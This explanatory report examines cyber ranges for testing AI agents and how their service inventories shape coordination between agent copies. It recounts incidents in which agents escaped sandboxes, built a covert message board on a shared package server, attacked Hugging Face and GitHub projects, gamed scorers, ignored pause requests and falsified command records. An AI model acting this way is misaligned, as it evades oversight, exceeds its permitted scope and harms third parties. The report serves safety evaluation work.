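# Cyber-range services and real internet services: what test ranges miss about coordination between AI agents

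## Cyber ranges, service inventories and what agents need to coordinate

A cyber range is a closed network of machines and services for testing or training in cyber attack and defence. NIST's *Cyber Ranges*, a leaflet from the US standards agency, describes a range as an interactive simulation of an organisation's network, systems and tools, connected to a simulated internet. A range can run on real equipment, virtual machines or both. Some ranges serve a single school, while others accept users from around the world. Students use them to practise, companies to rehearse incidents, and security teams to try out new procedures before using them on the working network.

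AI developers use closed networks of this kind to test agents, programs in which an AI model plans, runs commands and uses tools over many steps. Many copies of the same agent often run at once, and testers then want to know whether the copies can work together, or whether an agent can copy itself onto other machines (propagate). *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) lists collusion between agents among the risks of a whole system of agents that a study of one model will miss.

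Agents in a range have far fewer services to work with than agents on the internet, so a test of coordination depends partly on which services the range contains. Even one service can make a large difference. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating in separate, supposedly isolated environments used an internal server for software downloads as a message board, got from there onto the public internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

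### Why the tests run in closed networks

Breaking into a machine without its owner's permission is a crime in most countries, but on a cyber range the experimenter has permission to attack every target. An automated scenario on a range can also be repeated unchanged. Exercises with human teams are hard to compare because the teams attack and defend in different ways, as Yamin and Katt point out in *Use of Cyber Attack and defense agents in Cyber Ranges*.

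AI models need to be isolated during tests for a further reason. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident says that the company runs cyber evaluations without the classifiers that normally stop a model from pursuing high-risk activity, because it wants to measure the most the model can do. OpenAI calls the isolated environment a "sandbox", a word that NIST's *cyber range* glossary entry also uses. A sandbox may be much smaller than a range that imitates a company's whole network, but in both it matters what the agents inside can reach. Isolation sometimes fails, and Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during tests before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

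Completely sealing a test environment for AI agents is often impractical, because many tasks need software packages or web pages. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, described a similar difficulty with ordinary software. Lampson wanted to run an untrusted program so that it could not pass data to anyone except its caller. Forbidding the program to call any other program would be sufficient, but Lampson called that rule quite impractical. In OpenAI's research environment, some workloads were to have no internet or tools, while others got limited browsing or an internal mirror of the public package registries, the servers from which programs download software components. Each such form of access adds a service that several agents may share.

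### Service inventories and affordances

A service inventory is the full list of services, domains and hosting options that agents in a range can reach, and what each one lets them do. For judging coordination, each entry has to record which agents can read from the service, which can write to it and under whose credentials, how long the data stays, and whether the service is the real program or an imitation. A list of names alone ("web, email, package mirror") is of little use for this. Access can vary by workload, as it did at OpenAI, so one inventory may not be accurate for every test run on the same machines.

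Each thing a service lets an agent do is an affordance. The term's meaning in AI auditing comes from *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023), a paper by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research. It defines available affordances as the "environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world that are available to a system". This includes uses the designer did not intend, so if a download server happens to accept uploads, uploading is one of its affordances.

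Sharkey and colleagues use the term to distinguish three senses of "capability". A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it can do now, with the affordances it has. Its reachable capabilities are its contextual ones plus anything it could do with further affordances it can obtain from its current position. In their example, a model cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web. Addition is therefore a reachable capability but not a contextual one, because the model can open a calculator page.

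Ten copies of an agent in ten perfectly sealed containers have no contextual capability to coordinate, however well they could coordinate elsewhere. If a tester reports that they failed to coordinate, the containers explain the failure. Reachable capabilities are harder to determine because the tester has to work out what the agents could open up from inside, and an inventory copied from the design documents won't show this.

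### What a command channel requires

A command channel is any route that copies of an agent use to pass instructions, results or files to one another or to machines they control. The name echoes "command and control", the sixth of seven phases in Lockheed Martin's cyber kill chain, a common model of the stages of an intrusion.

Older research on computer security supplies most of the requirements. Kemmerer (1983), in *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology*, set out four minimum criteria for a storage channel, in which one process alters an item of data and another interprets the alteration:

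- both processes have access to the same attribute of a shared resource;
- the sender can make that attribute change;
- the receiver can detect the change;
- some mechanism starts the exchange and keeps its steps in order.

Kemmerer was writing about processes on one computer that are already colluding. For agent copies that start separately and may never run at the same time, it helps to divide the requirements differently, into five parts.

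Shared writable state, a place where one copy can leave data that another can read, meets the first three criteria. A file or a database record is enough. Kemmerer's examples include a file lock, which people don't usually think of as a container for data.

The copies must also be able to find the same place. Colluding programmers can agree on one beforehand, but separate agent copies may not have done so. They could still converge on the same place, especially if there are few to try. In May 2026 one OpenAI agent left a note on the package server asking for a missing file, and by the next day other agents were finding similar notes.

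A copy that finds a message also needs some way to tell that another copy left it, rather than a stranger, a piece of software or a defender setting a trap. Kemmerer and Lampson had little reason to dwell on recognition, since their sender and receiver are partners from the start. The problem could be serious on a public website, but it nearly disappears in a range without other users, because an unexplained note there almost certainly came from another copy.

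Persistence matters because a copy of an agent stops when it finishes its task or runs out of time, and its container may be deleted. Two of Lampson's examples show the difference persistence makes. In one, a program writes data to a permanent file, and the program's owner can collect it at any time later. In the other, the file is temporary, so the owner has to keep checking for it and read it before the program finishes. Agents that run one after another need something like the permanent file. A location on a public service where one party leaves a message for another to collect later is called a dead drop.

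Finally, Kemmerer recommends working out a channel's capacity in bits per second before deciding whether to block it, add noise to it or ignore it. The capacity the copies need depends on what they have to send. At 10 bits per second, a 200-character note (1,600 bits, at eight bits a character) takes under three minutes, while a one-megabyte program takes more than nine days. A channel that slow could carry a password or a short instruction but would be nearly useless for sharing tools.

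### A model of who can send to whom

The first two requirements, shared state and a common location, fit into a small model. Copy *i* can send to copy *j* through service *s* if *i* can write to *s*, *j* can read from *s*, and both can find the location. Write W(i, s) = 1 if copy *i* can write to the service, R(j, s) = 1 if copy *j* can read from it, and F(i, j, s) = 1 if both can find the place; otherwise each is 0. Then *i* can send directly to *j* when at least one service satisfies

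W(i, s) × R(j, s) × F(i, j, s) = 1.

W and R together form a cut-down access matrix, a table of what each user or program may do to each object. This way of describing protection goes back to work such as Lampson's *Protection* (1971).

Suppose there are four copies and three services: a web page that all four can read but none can change, private storage for each copy that no other copy can open, and a package mirror that the inventory lists as read-only. Assume for now that every copy can find every location it has access to. The four copies form 4 × 3 = 12 ordered pairs. Order matters because a copy that can send to another cannot necessarily get a reply.

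| Service | Copies that can write | Copies that can read | Ordered pairs connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | none | all four | 0 |
| Private storage | its owner | its owner | 0 |
| Package mirror, as listed | none | all four | 0 |
| Package mirror, if in fact writable | all four | all four | 12 |

The copies can read the web page but cannot write to it. Each copy can read and write only its own private storage, and as Kemmerer observes, a process that can sense only its own changes has no channel. According to the inventory, then, no copy can send anything to another. If the mirror actually accepts uploads, that one wrong entry raises the number of connected pairs from 0 to 12, the maximum. This is close to what happened at OpenAI, where the agents held shared credentials for the package server and started leaving notes on it without needing a software flaw.

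Partial access gives numbers in between. For a single service, the number of ordered pairs is the number of writers times the number of readers, minus the number of copies that are both. If only one of the four copies can upload to the mirror and all four can read it, there are 1 × 4 − 1 = 3 pairs. If all four can upload and read but only two can find the place where messages go, there are 2. With *n* copies and one fully shared service, there are n(n − 1). Greenblatt (2026), summarising an investigation by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, put the number of agents that used the OpenAI message board at about 1,200. That would make about 1.4 million ordered pairs, though nothing suggests that more than a fraction of those pairs exchanged messages.

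Messages can also travel by relay. If copy 1 can write where copy 2 reads, and copy 2 can write somewhere else where copy 3 reads, then copy 3 can receive what copy 1 wrote without access to the place where copy 1 wrote it. Bishop and Snyder (1979), in *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System*, called this *de facto* transfer, as opposed to *de jure* transfer, in which the user acquires direct authority to read the information. Checking permissions pair by pair misses relays, so a tester also has to follow the chains. Kemmerer's method includes a step for this.

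The model is crude. It overcounts when a service wipes its files before anyone reads them or when the copies cannot recognise each other's messages, and it undercounts when a service that looks read-only can still carry a signal. Lampson described a system in which a program with only read access to a file could signal to another program, because opening the file affected what the other could do with it. Lampson also doubted that any rigorous method would find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, so a zero in the table may mean that the search missed a channel.

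### How a range's inventory differs from the internet

Whether a result from a range holds on the internet is a question of external validity. The psychologist Donald Campbell introduced the distinction between internal and external validity in a 1957 paper, and Campbell and Stanley (1963) built on it in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, a survey of methods for research on teaching. Internal validity concerns whether the treatment made a difference in a particular experiment. External validity concerns the "populations, settings, treatment variables, and measurement variables" to which the effect can be generalized. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experiments and Generalized Causal Inference*, describe it as whether a causal relationship holds over variations in persons, settings, treatments and outcomes. In a range test, the agent copies take the place of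 the persons, the service inventory is a large part of the setting, the treatment might be a new tool or a different instruction, and the outcome is whatever the scorer counts.

Shadish, Cook and Campbell use the term "construct validity" for a separate problem, which is whether what an experiment used and measured represents the concept it was meant to study. A range with no shared writable state has a construct validity problem if its results are reported as "ability to coordinate", regardless of whether those results carry over to the internet.

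The most obvious difference between a range and the internet is that a range lacks many services. NIST describes ranges as reproducing services such as web pages and email according to the customer's needs, so services the customer didn't ask for are missing. In the read-write model, removing a service can reduce the number of connected pairs but never increase it, provided the copies get no better at finding places on the remaining services. Missing services therefore tend to make a range understate how many channels agents would have on the internet.

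Other services are mocked, meaning that a stand-in imitates the real service's responses without its users, checks or consequences. A mock can make coordination look either harder or easier than it would be on the real service. A mocked file host might acknowledge an upload but discard the file, so the log shows a successful write that no other copy of the agent can read. Another mock might open an account for any agent that asks, when the real company would require a phone code or a payment card. A tester can catch the discarded upload by having one copy write something and another try to read it, but this test won't reveal the missing identity check.

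Even a range full of real, working software lacks the people who would normally run and use it. Yamin and Katt note that training simulations have static defences, such as firewalls and access controls, but no active opposition that monitors logs and blocks connections. To supply some of what is missing, their own exercise system has to generate ordinary network traffic, emulate harmless users and deploy defence agents. Without operators, nobody deletes a suspicious file or suspends an account, so messages in a command channel may last longer than they would outside the range. There are also no strangers to find the messages, reply to them or report them. A range can therefore overstate how long a channel would last, while also understating how many channels are open to agents.

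## Which services published ranges provide

Most ranges for AI agents imitate a company's internal network. They contain web servers, databases, account directories and sometimes mail servers, and the agent has to break in and take control of as many machines as it can. Published descriptions rarely mention the outside services that staff use, such as chat platforms, social media or rented cloud servers.

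Some testers have in effect added those services by leaving the internet connection open. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, left it open by default in its cyber tests until July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how one agent used the connection to leave public messages that later agents found.

### Machines and internal services

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a range with an unusually full inventory. It has eight separate networks of 15 to 23 machines each, 156 in all. Only 43 machines lie on the route the designers expect an attacker to take, and the other 113 are decoys or supporting services. The software includes a wiki, a code-hosting server, a system that builds and tests programs automatically, databases and file shares. A second set of tests uses 15 real web applications, including WordPress and the forum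 program phpBB.

Several of these programs could hold messages, since multiple users can edit a wiki page or a code repository, and people use forums to write to one another. Liu and colleagues instead use the wiki in one task to store login details that the agent needs for the code-hosting server. No agent they tested completed that route without hints. Agents in different trials couldn't have used the wiki to communicate, because the test software gives each trial its own copy of the network and cleans up afterwards.

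The best system in these tests was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 running in the company's coding agent, Codex. Given only a starting address, it completed 31.7% of the tasks that involve spreading through a network, averaged over three attempts. With specific hints about the weaknesses, it completed 46.3%. The other five systems completed 5.7% to 15.0% without hints. Each attempt had a limit of 500 steps and two hours.

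Building such networks by hand is slow. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates the work. Its agents first attack individual vulnerable programs to learn what each break-in requires and what it makes possible. The system then links compatible programs into an attack route across three network tiers and runs the whole attack to check that it works. Of 1,840 candidate ranges, 1,148 passed this check. They cover 287 routes, each set in four networks of different sizes. In test runs where an agent broke into the first machine, it failed to complete the rest of the route between 24.5% and 47.0% of the time.

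*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) uses three kinds of existing ranges and tests the effect of adding AI defenders to some of them. The first kind consists of two commercial training labs from Hack The Box, one with 2 machines and the other with 15. The second is MHBench, an open-source platform whose networks have up to 30 machines. The third consists of two professional exercises from the company CYBER RANGES. One imitates a technology firm with about 20 machines and 22 user accounts, and the other imitates a healthcare provider and a government agency with about 15 machines between them. Both exercises have working mail servers, account directories, firewalls, workstations and central security monitoring.

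With no defender present, an attacker running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 took over 11 of the 13 machines it found at the technology firm in just over four hours. The other exercise took about 48 hours over five sessions, and by the end the attacker controlled 16 machines, including some that belonged to the story's earlier, fictional intruder. On MHBench, the same model captured 67 of 164 flags, or 41%. A flag is data that the designers plant on a machine so that an agent can prove it got there.

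AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), it has separate account directories for corporate, management and research systems. It also has single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated protection on individual machines. AISI did not plant a route through it. The agent starts on an attack machine with no login details for the company's systems and must gain administrative control of the research systems.

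*OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The simulated network is small and entirely on-premises, without the cloud login services that most organisations now use. AISI itself called such a network unusual today.

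AISI has used simpler ranges since before Zero Energy. For its study *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI tested seven models on two custom-built ranges. In a note in SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, AISI thanks the security company for helping to design and build them. One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, is a corporate network with a 32-step attack, and another, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system. A later version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The step count measures the length of the intended attack and doesn't show where agents could leave messages. Liu and colleagues list The Last Ones as not open source, so outside researchers can't simply run it to check where they could.

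### Access to the internet

AISI's tests in July 2026 compared an existing range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access, partly so that they could download tools and partly because a human attacker would have it. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public GitHub project and created several false identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code.

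The agents used GitHub accounts, public discussion on GitHub and an online file-transfer service. None of these belonged to the simulated network, so a list of the software inside the range would not have included them. *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) quotes AISI's acknowledgement, in its technical report, that nobody had explicitly told the agents which behaviour on the internet was off limits.

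AISI now says that internet access must be justified for each evaluation, and that it is building finer network controls into its ranges. Zero Energy is a strong test of breaking into a company network, but AISI ran it with the internet off, so agents had no public service through which to coordinate.

AgentCyberRange seems to fall in between. Liu and colleagues tell agents in the prompts that the network is up and that they can install more software, which implies a connection to public package registries. They also write that they restrict the systems under test to the benchmark's targets. They don't explain how far the connection reaches, so it is unclear whether agents could have posted anything on public websites.

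Internet access also affected one of the Hack The Box tests. A team of agents appeared to have captured 19 of 27 flags, but it had looked up published solutions, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues could verify only 14. They added a prompt rule against looking up solutions. For future tests, they recommend isolating the network or automatically tracking where an agent's answers come from.

Agents' actual access may differ from the design. In Zero Energy, a mistake in the router's settings let the models connect directly to protected internal services that they should have reached only after breaking into other machines. AISI found a different kind of leak in April 2026, when it put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox. Despite precautions, the agent identified AISI by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators. Neither case involved a command channel.

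### Users and defenders

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues gave their AI defenders administrator passwords and, in the two professional exercises, a 30-minute head start. With Claude Opus 4.6 on both sides, the number of machines lost at the technology firm fell from 11 to 6, and the attack took about 12 hours instead of 4. In the healthcare and government exercise, the number fell from 16 to 0. On two MHBench networks, a single defender with access to every machine reduced the flags the attacker captured from 6 of 6 to none on one network and from 20 of 30 to none on the other.

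A defender doesn't always provide much opposition. When the researchers replaced the defending model with a smaller one, alias2-mini, the technology firm again lost 11 machines, as it had with no defender. The healthcare and government exercise again lost none, but the researchers mainly credit strong passwords and other protections already in place. The defender had put some of its firewall rules on its own machine instead of on the firewalls. The researchers ran each pairing of exercise and defending model only once, and they say that such variable behaviour needs repeated trials.

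Some of AgentCyberRange's networks have antivirus software, and selected ones have a simulated defender that reacts to events such as repeated failed logins. AISI acknowledged that its earlier ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy has automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack.

Simulated users are rarer. The technology firm's 22 accounts have no simulated users. In the healthcare and government exercise, the attacker sent 21 phishing emails, which are meant to trick people into doing something unsafe. They failed in part because there was nobody to open them. Two agents with access to the same mail server could still have emailed each other, so a range's email can hold messages between agents even when there are no users to deceive.

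### The inventories compared

The table covers the main kinds of service in four test settings. "Online" means the service was on the real internet, where an agent could reach it but couldn't necessarily open an account. "Not stated" means the main description of the range doesn't mention the service, though the range may still have included it. RangeFactory has no column because its 1,148 ranges contain different mixtures of software.

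| Service | AISI tests, July 2026 | Zero Energy | AgentCyberRange | Professional exercises in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | AISI | Help Net Security; Mathur | Liu and colleagues | Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues |
| Internet access | Present | Absent | Present for installing software; otherwise not stated | Not stated |
| Cloud hosting | Present (online) | Absent | Not stated | Not stated |
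| Domain registration | Present (online) | Absent | Not stated | Not stated |
| Email | Present (online) | Not stated | Not stated | Present |
| Chat | Present (online) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Social media | Present (online) | Absent | Not stated | Not stated |
| Code hosting | Present (online; agents used it) | Not stated | Present | Not stated |
| Wiki or forum | Present (online) | Not stated | Present | Not stated |
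| File sharing | Present (online; agents used it) | Not stated | Present | Not stated |
| AI model interfaces | Present (online) | Not stated | Present for the agent's own model | Not stated |
| Other users | Present (real people online) | Absent | Not stated | Mocked (accounts without people) |
| Active defenders | Not stated | Absent | Present in some networks | Present in some tests |

Apart from the tests with open internet access, no column has a confirmed chat platform, social media site, domain registrar or cloud host. Agents could use these services to set up their own meeting place outside the network they are attacking. The internal services that appear, such as code hosting and email, belong to the target company, so an agent usually has to break in before it can use them.

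An agent in AgentCyberRange sends requests to an AI model on the developer's servers through a program in the agent's container, which also records them. The range therefore needs at least one outside connection for the agent to work. If an agent copied its program to another machine, the copy would also need access to a model. Liu and colleagues don't say whether a compromised machine in their networks could get that access.

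### Why designers leave services out

Safety is the most obvious reason. In AISI's tests, agents sent messages to real people, and GitHub had to help remove what the agents had left behind. Extra services also give an agent more to attack. When the attackers in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* couldn't reach their intended targets, they turned to the platform hosting the range, its management network and the defender's machine. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had to tell the attackers explicitly that these were out of scope.

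Researchers also can't authorise attacks on a public platform or its users. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' activity in AISI's tests broke its terms of service. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by running all their applications locally. They reported previously unknown flaws to the developers and included these flaws in the dataset only after a disclosure process.

Outside services also make a test hard to repeat. When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran an earlier Claude model on the larger Hack The Box lab, 8 of 10 attempts ended early because of lost connections or tools that stopped responding. Hack The Box had also closed Battlegrounds, a separate service that earlier research depended on, so nobody can now repeat those experiments. A test that relied on a social media site would be similarly hard to repeat whenever the site changed its rules or removed an account. AgentCyberRange,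 by contrast, can restore each network to its starting state before the next attempt.

Even when designers want more realism, the work involved and technical problems limit what they can include. Six senior security experts took part in building AgentCyberRange. AISI turned off a set of Windows security features in Zero Energy because they didn't work well on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. RangeFactory takes much less work per range, since setting up a candidate and completing the first check takes 16.2 minutes on average. But Jiang and colleagues choose programs for the attack route by their known weaknesses, so a messaging service would be included in that route only if it had a suitable flaw.

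This selection rule reflects a wider focus on intrusion. Liu and colleagues concentrate on two stages of an attack, breaking into a web application and then spreading through the network, because they consider these the most critical. They say they do not cover phishing, attacks on cloud permissions, supply-chain compromise or social engineering. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) likewise explains GPT-6 Astra's "Critical" cyber rating as the ability to find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. A range can provide good evidence about that ability even if it contains no service through which two agents could communicate.

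Testers turned to ranges largely because agents were getting too good at capture-the-flag tasks, short puzzles that each end in a planted piece of data. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports a 93% success rate on one such set, Cybench. The talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, from February 2025, criticises the puzzles as unrealistic, limited in complexity and poor at representing defensive monitoring. Ranges address these complaints with more machines, longer attacks and more security tools. A tester mainly interested in coordination would probably have started by adding services where agents could meet.

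### Whether agents can choose their own channel

AgentCyberRange tests command channels between an agent and the machines it has taken over. The agent can't reach many of the machines directly, so it has to route its commands through one it already controls. Some machines also restart during the task, so the agent needs a way to get back in. Liu and colleagues supply programs for setting up these connections and explain in the prompt how to use them, although agents can install others. The scorer only checks whether the agent has left a marker file on each machine and doesn't score the route itself.

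Other tests specify more of the attack path. RangeFactory checks a fixed sequence of hidden objectives, one on each vulnerable machine. *CyScenarioBench*, from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, uses attack trees, which set out the possible steps of an attack and what each step requires. This makes it easier to find where an agent failed. But a new way for two agents to exchange information would count only if it helped them complete a step the designers had already included.

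Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues come closest to a planned test of coordination. On the larger Hack The Box lab, they compared a single agent, a group of agents working in parallel with separate contexts, and a group that shared a communication channel. The lead agent decided how many helpers to create. With Claude Opus 4.6, all three setups captured 14 of 27 flags, after the researchers discounted answers that the group with the channel had looked up. The channel therefore brought no verified advantage. The researchers provided it ready-made, so the comparison doesn't show whether the agents could have built one, and one lab is too little evidence to judge how useful a channel would be elsewhere.

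Information also passed between agents in ways nobody had planned. In one of the same group's experiments, the attacker and the defender ran on a shared management machine, where the attacker read the defender's instructions, including administrator passwords. The researchers then moved the agents to separate machines. In another experiment, the monitoring system recorded the defender's commands, and the attacker recovered a newly changed password from those records. Two cooperating agents could have used the shared machine or the monitoring records to pass information deliberately.

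RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports a similar effect between agents that were not opponents. One model used progress that another model had already made on the same target system, which saved it time and money. A tester who doesn't reset the target between runs may credit the second agent with some of the first agent's work. There is no sign that the first model left anything on purpose, so this is weaker evidence of coordination than a message would be.

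In AISI's July tests, an agent chose to post publicly on GitHub, offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse accounts and files that it had left there. Later agents found and used them. GitHub thus served as a dead drop, and the shared accounts could spare later agents from opening their own.

AISI found this by accident while testing whether agents could solve the range, and it didn't report how much the collaboration helped. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the agents believe they couldn't solve the task without going beyond its intended scope, which may have pushed them towards unusual methods. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is in other conditions. To study this behaviour with the internet off, a tester would need to put a working code-hosting service inside the range, let agents from different runs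 share it, and keep what they wrote there between runs.

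## How isolated agents built a message board from one shared service

AISI's agents left their messages on GitHub, whereas OpenAI's agents started with an internal server. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a paper that reproduces the incident to draw lessons for safety testing, divides it into four steps. An agent writes stray files to a shared server, another notices such files and asks for help, others post solutions, and an agent uses one of the solutions to escape. Everything before the escape took place on OpenAI's infrastructure.

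### The sandbox

OpenAI gave each run its own container, an isolated software environment with a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install packages. Separate controls governed the container's network connections. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone in most training and evaluation runs, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). In a fraction of runs, it turned on a tool that let a model delegate work to other agents and exchange messages with them.

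OpenAI used Artifactory, a JFrog program, as its internal package mirror to fetch packages from the internet for the containers. Some workloads could also read web pages through a cache called WebCache. Containers that were not connected to one another were all connected to the Artifactory server, and many logged in with the same credentials.

Agents could also see which packages others were fetching from that server, even before any of them had written a message. Artifactory doesn't keep its users' activity separate, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the report on its work with Redwood Research. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) relates the incident to stigmergy, which means coordination through the traces that actions leave in a shared medium. Biologists first described stigmergy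 in termites building a nest.

### The first board, May to July

The earliest file that OpenAI knows an agent wrote to Artifactory dates from 20 April 2026. OpenAI gives more detail about a case on 8 May, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet for a training task using material on Google Drive. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, because the agent had no internet access and couldn't open the links. The agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed, but its attempt left a file on the server.

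On 12 May another agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't get. It reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have the file, so it left a note on Artifactory asking for an upload. Its reasoning shows that it didn't expect an answer. From 13 May, other agents probing the server found notes like this and began adding their own, until the notes worked as a message board.

The agents didn't need a software flaw to build the message board, because their shared download credentials also let them upload files. Agents later exploited flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet on 26 May and to gain administrator rights on 26 June, and they used the board to share what they had learned. By 17 June they were also holding two-way exchanges on a second Artifactory server.

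Late on 4 July, the volume of agent activity made the original server unavailable. OpenAI took it offline the next day, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt server running early on 6 July. The rebuild blocked a known route to administrator rights and removed the shared credentials from new workloads. It also erased the message board, but only as a side effect, because the people leading the response hadn't understood what the board was. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

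### The new board of 8 July

OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent receives a program with a specified flaw and must exploit that flaw to capture a flag. Most of the agents that later used the board were copies of an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

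Some agents were communicating through Artifactory again by 17:00 UTC on 8 July. At about 23:00, an agent started what became the main board, apparently unaware of the smaller one. It later called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. It had already found that it could create folders on the server. It had also concluded that its task was impossible, because nothing else in the target program used the output of the flaw it was supposed to exploit. It had noticed other agents on the same server, so it put a request for help in a folder's name.

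According to OpenAI, the agent created its folders without logging in. As METR understands it, permission to install packages was enough to do this. The rebuild had removed the old credentials, but agents could still write to the server.

Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR sorted the traffic with pattern-matching rules and counted about 37,400 messages that shared information or ideas, 19,300 questions or requests, and 6,700 reports of results. The agents also sent about 5,200 files. A folder name can hold only a short text, so agents split each file into pieces and stored them across an average of nearly 190 entries.

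On 20 July, OpenAI's staff disabled 311 repositories (sections of the server) that agents had used for message boards. That number is hard to reconcile with METR's description of one dominant board. OpenAI estimates that a single repository held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through Artifactory in the period METR studied. The explanation may be that most of the 311 carried very little traffic, or that agents started using them in the week after that period ended.

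### How agents found the board and divided the work

No person told the agents about the board. Most agents that found it had an impossible task and were searching Artifactory for a way to cheat. Messages began with the same two letters, which put them at the top of the listing that agents usually saw. METR was surprised by how quickly newcomers understood messages that seemed to lack context. It suggests that the agents already had much of the context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks.

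About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes and handed over its research. The new agent became a coordinator, and METR estimates that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that received these assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, 9 had received work that could be traced back to this coordinator.

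The agents aimed much of their work at the test's scorer. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed a scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. Different groups tried to swap the target program for an easier one, alter the transcripts or interfere with the scoring. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

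The agents also developed rules for shared work. They named an owner for each piece and used words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to keep others from interfering. In one team, a shared file disappeared and its owner didn't respond. Another member, which had a copy, looked up how long the team had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner thanked it afterwards. The rules worked less well in another case, when an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, heard nothing and went ahead.

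Some conventions took several attempts to catch on. An agent set up the first known personal mailbox, a folder for messages addressed to it, on the evening of 9 July, but no agent ever posted there. About five hours later, a different agent had the same idea because the main listing had become too crowded. This time other agents copied it, and one mailbox eventually held 124 entries.

On 13 July an agent accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an unwanted action. Agents then started signing important messages cryptographically so readers could check who had sent them. By the end of that day 19 agents had published the keys needed for checking and had sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without verifying it.

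A board that outlasts the agents using it also allows new kinds of experiment. An agent normally stops when it submits its answer, so it can't report how the scoring works. Some agents left programs running to post to the board after submission, and one of these programs revealed part of the command that started the scorer. These experiments could cause an agent to fail its own task, and agents recruited others that were near the end of their budgets or had little chance of passing.

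METR thinks that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached some of these results alone. It also says it can't easily tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer in the period METR studied. OpenAI describes agents that got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. It also describes a few that read the board, judged the activity unethical and left.

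### How METR and Redwood Research investigated

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them 1.2 million entries from the main board and, by the last visit, about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. To check whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators picked 100 random messages and looked for the agents that had written them. They found the exact action behind 93 messages and a probable author for six more. This check mattered because the roughly 285 transcripts they had used on earlier visits covered only about 30% of the activity.

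The three investigators couldn't read that much material in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol agents search and summarise it. The agents made errors, some of which the investigators didn't notice for a while. One researcher jokingly called the process a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models that had used the board, and METR says it can't rule out that the model gave a deliberately misleading account.

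Many of the transcripts lack a small part of the agent's activity, and in about 7% of them agents had falsified some records of their own commands. The falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests, but subtler ones would have been harder to spot. These defects cast little doubt on the board's existence or approximate size, because the investigators had the messages. METR's descriptions of why particular agents acted as they did are less certain.

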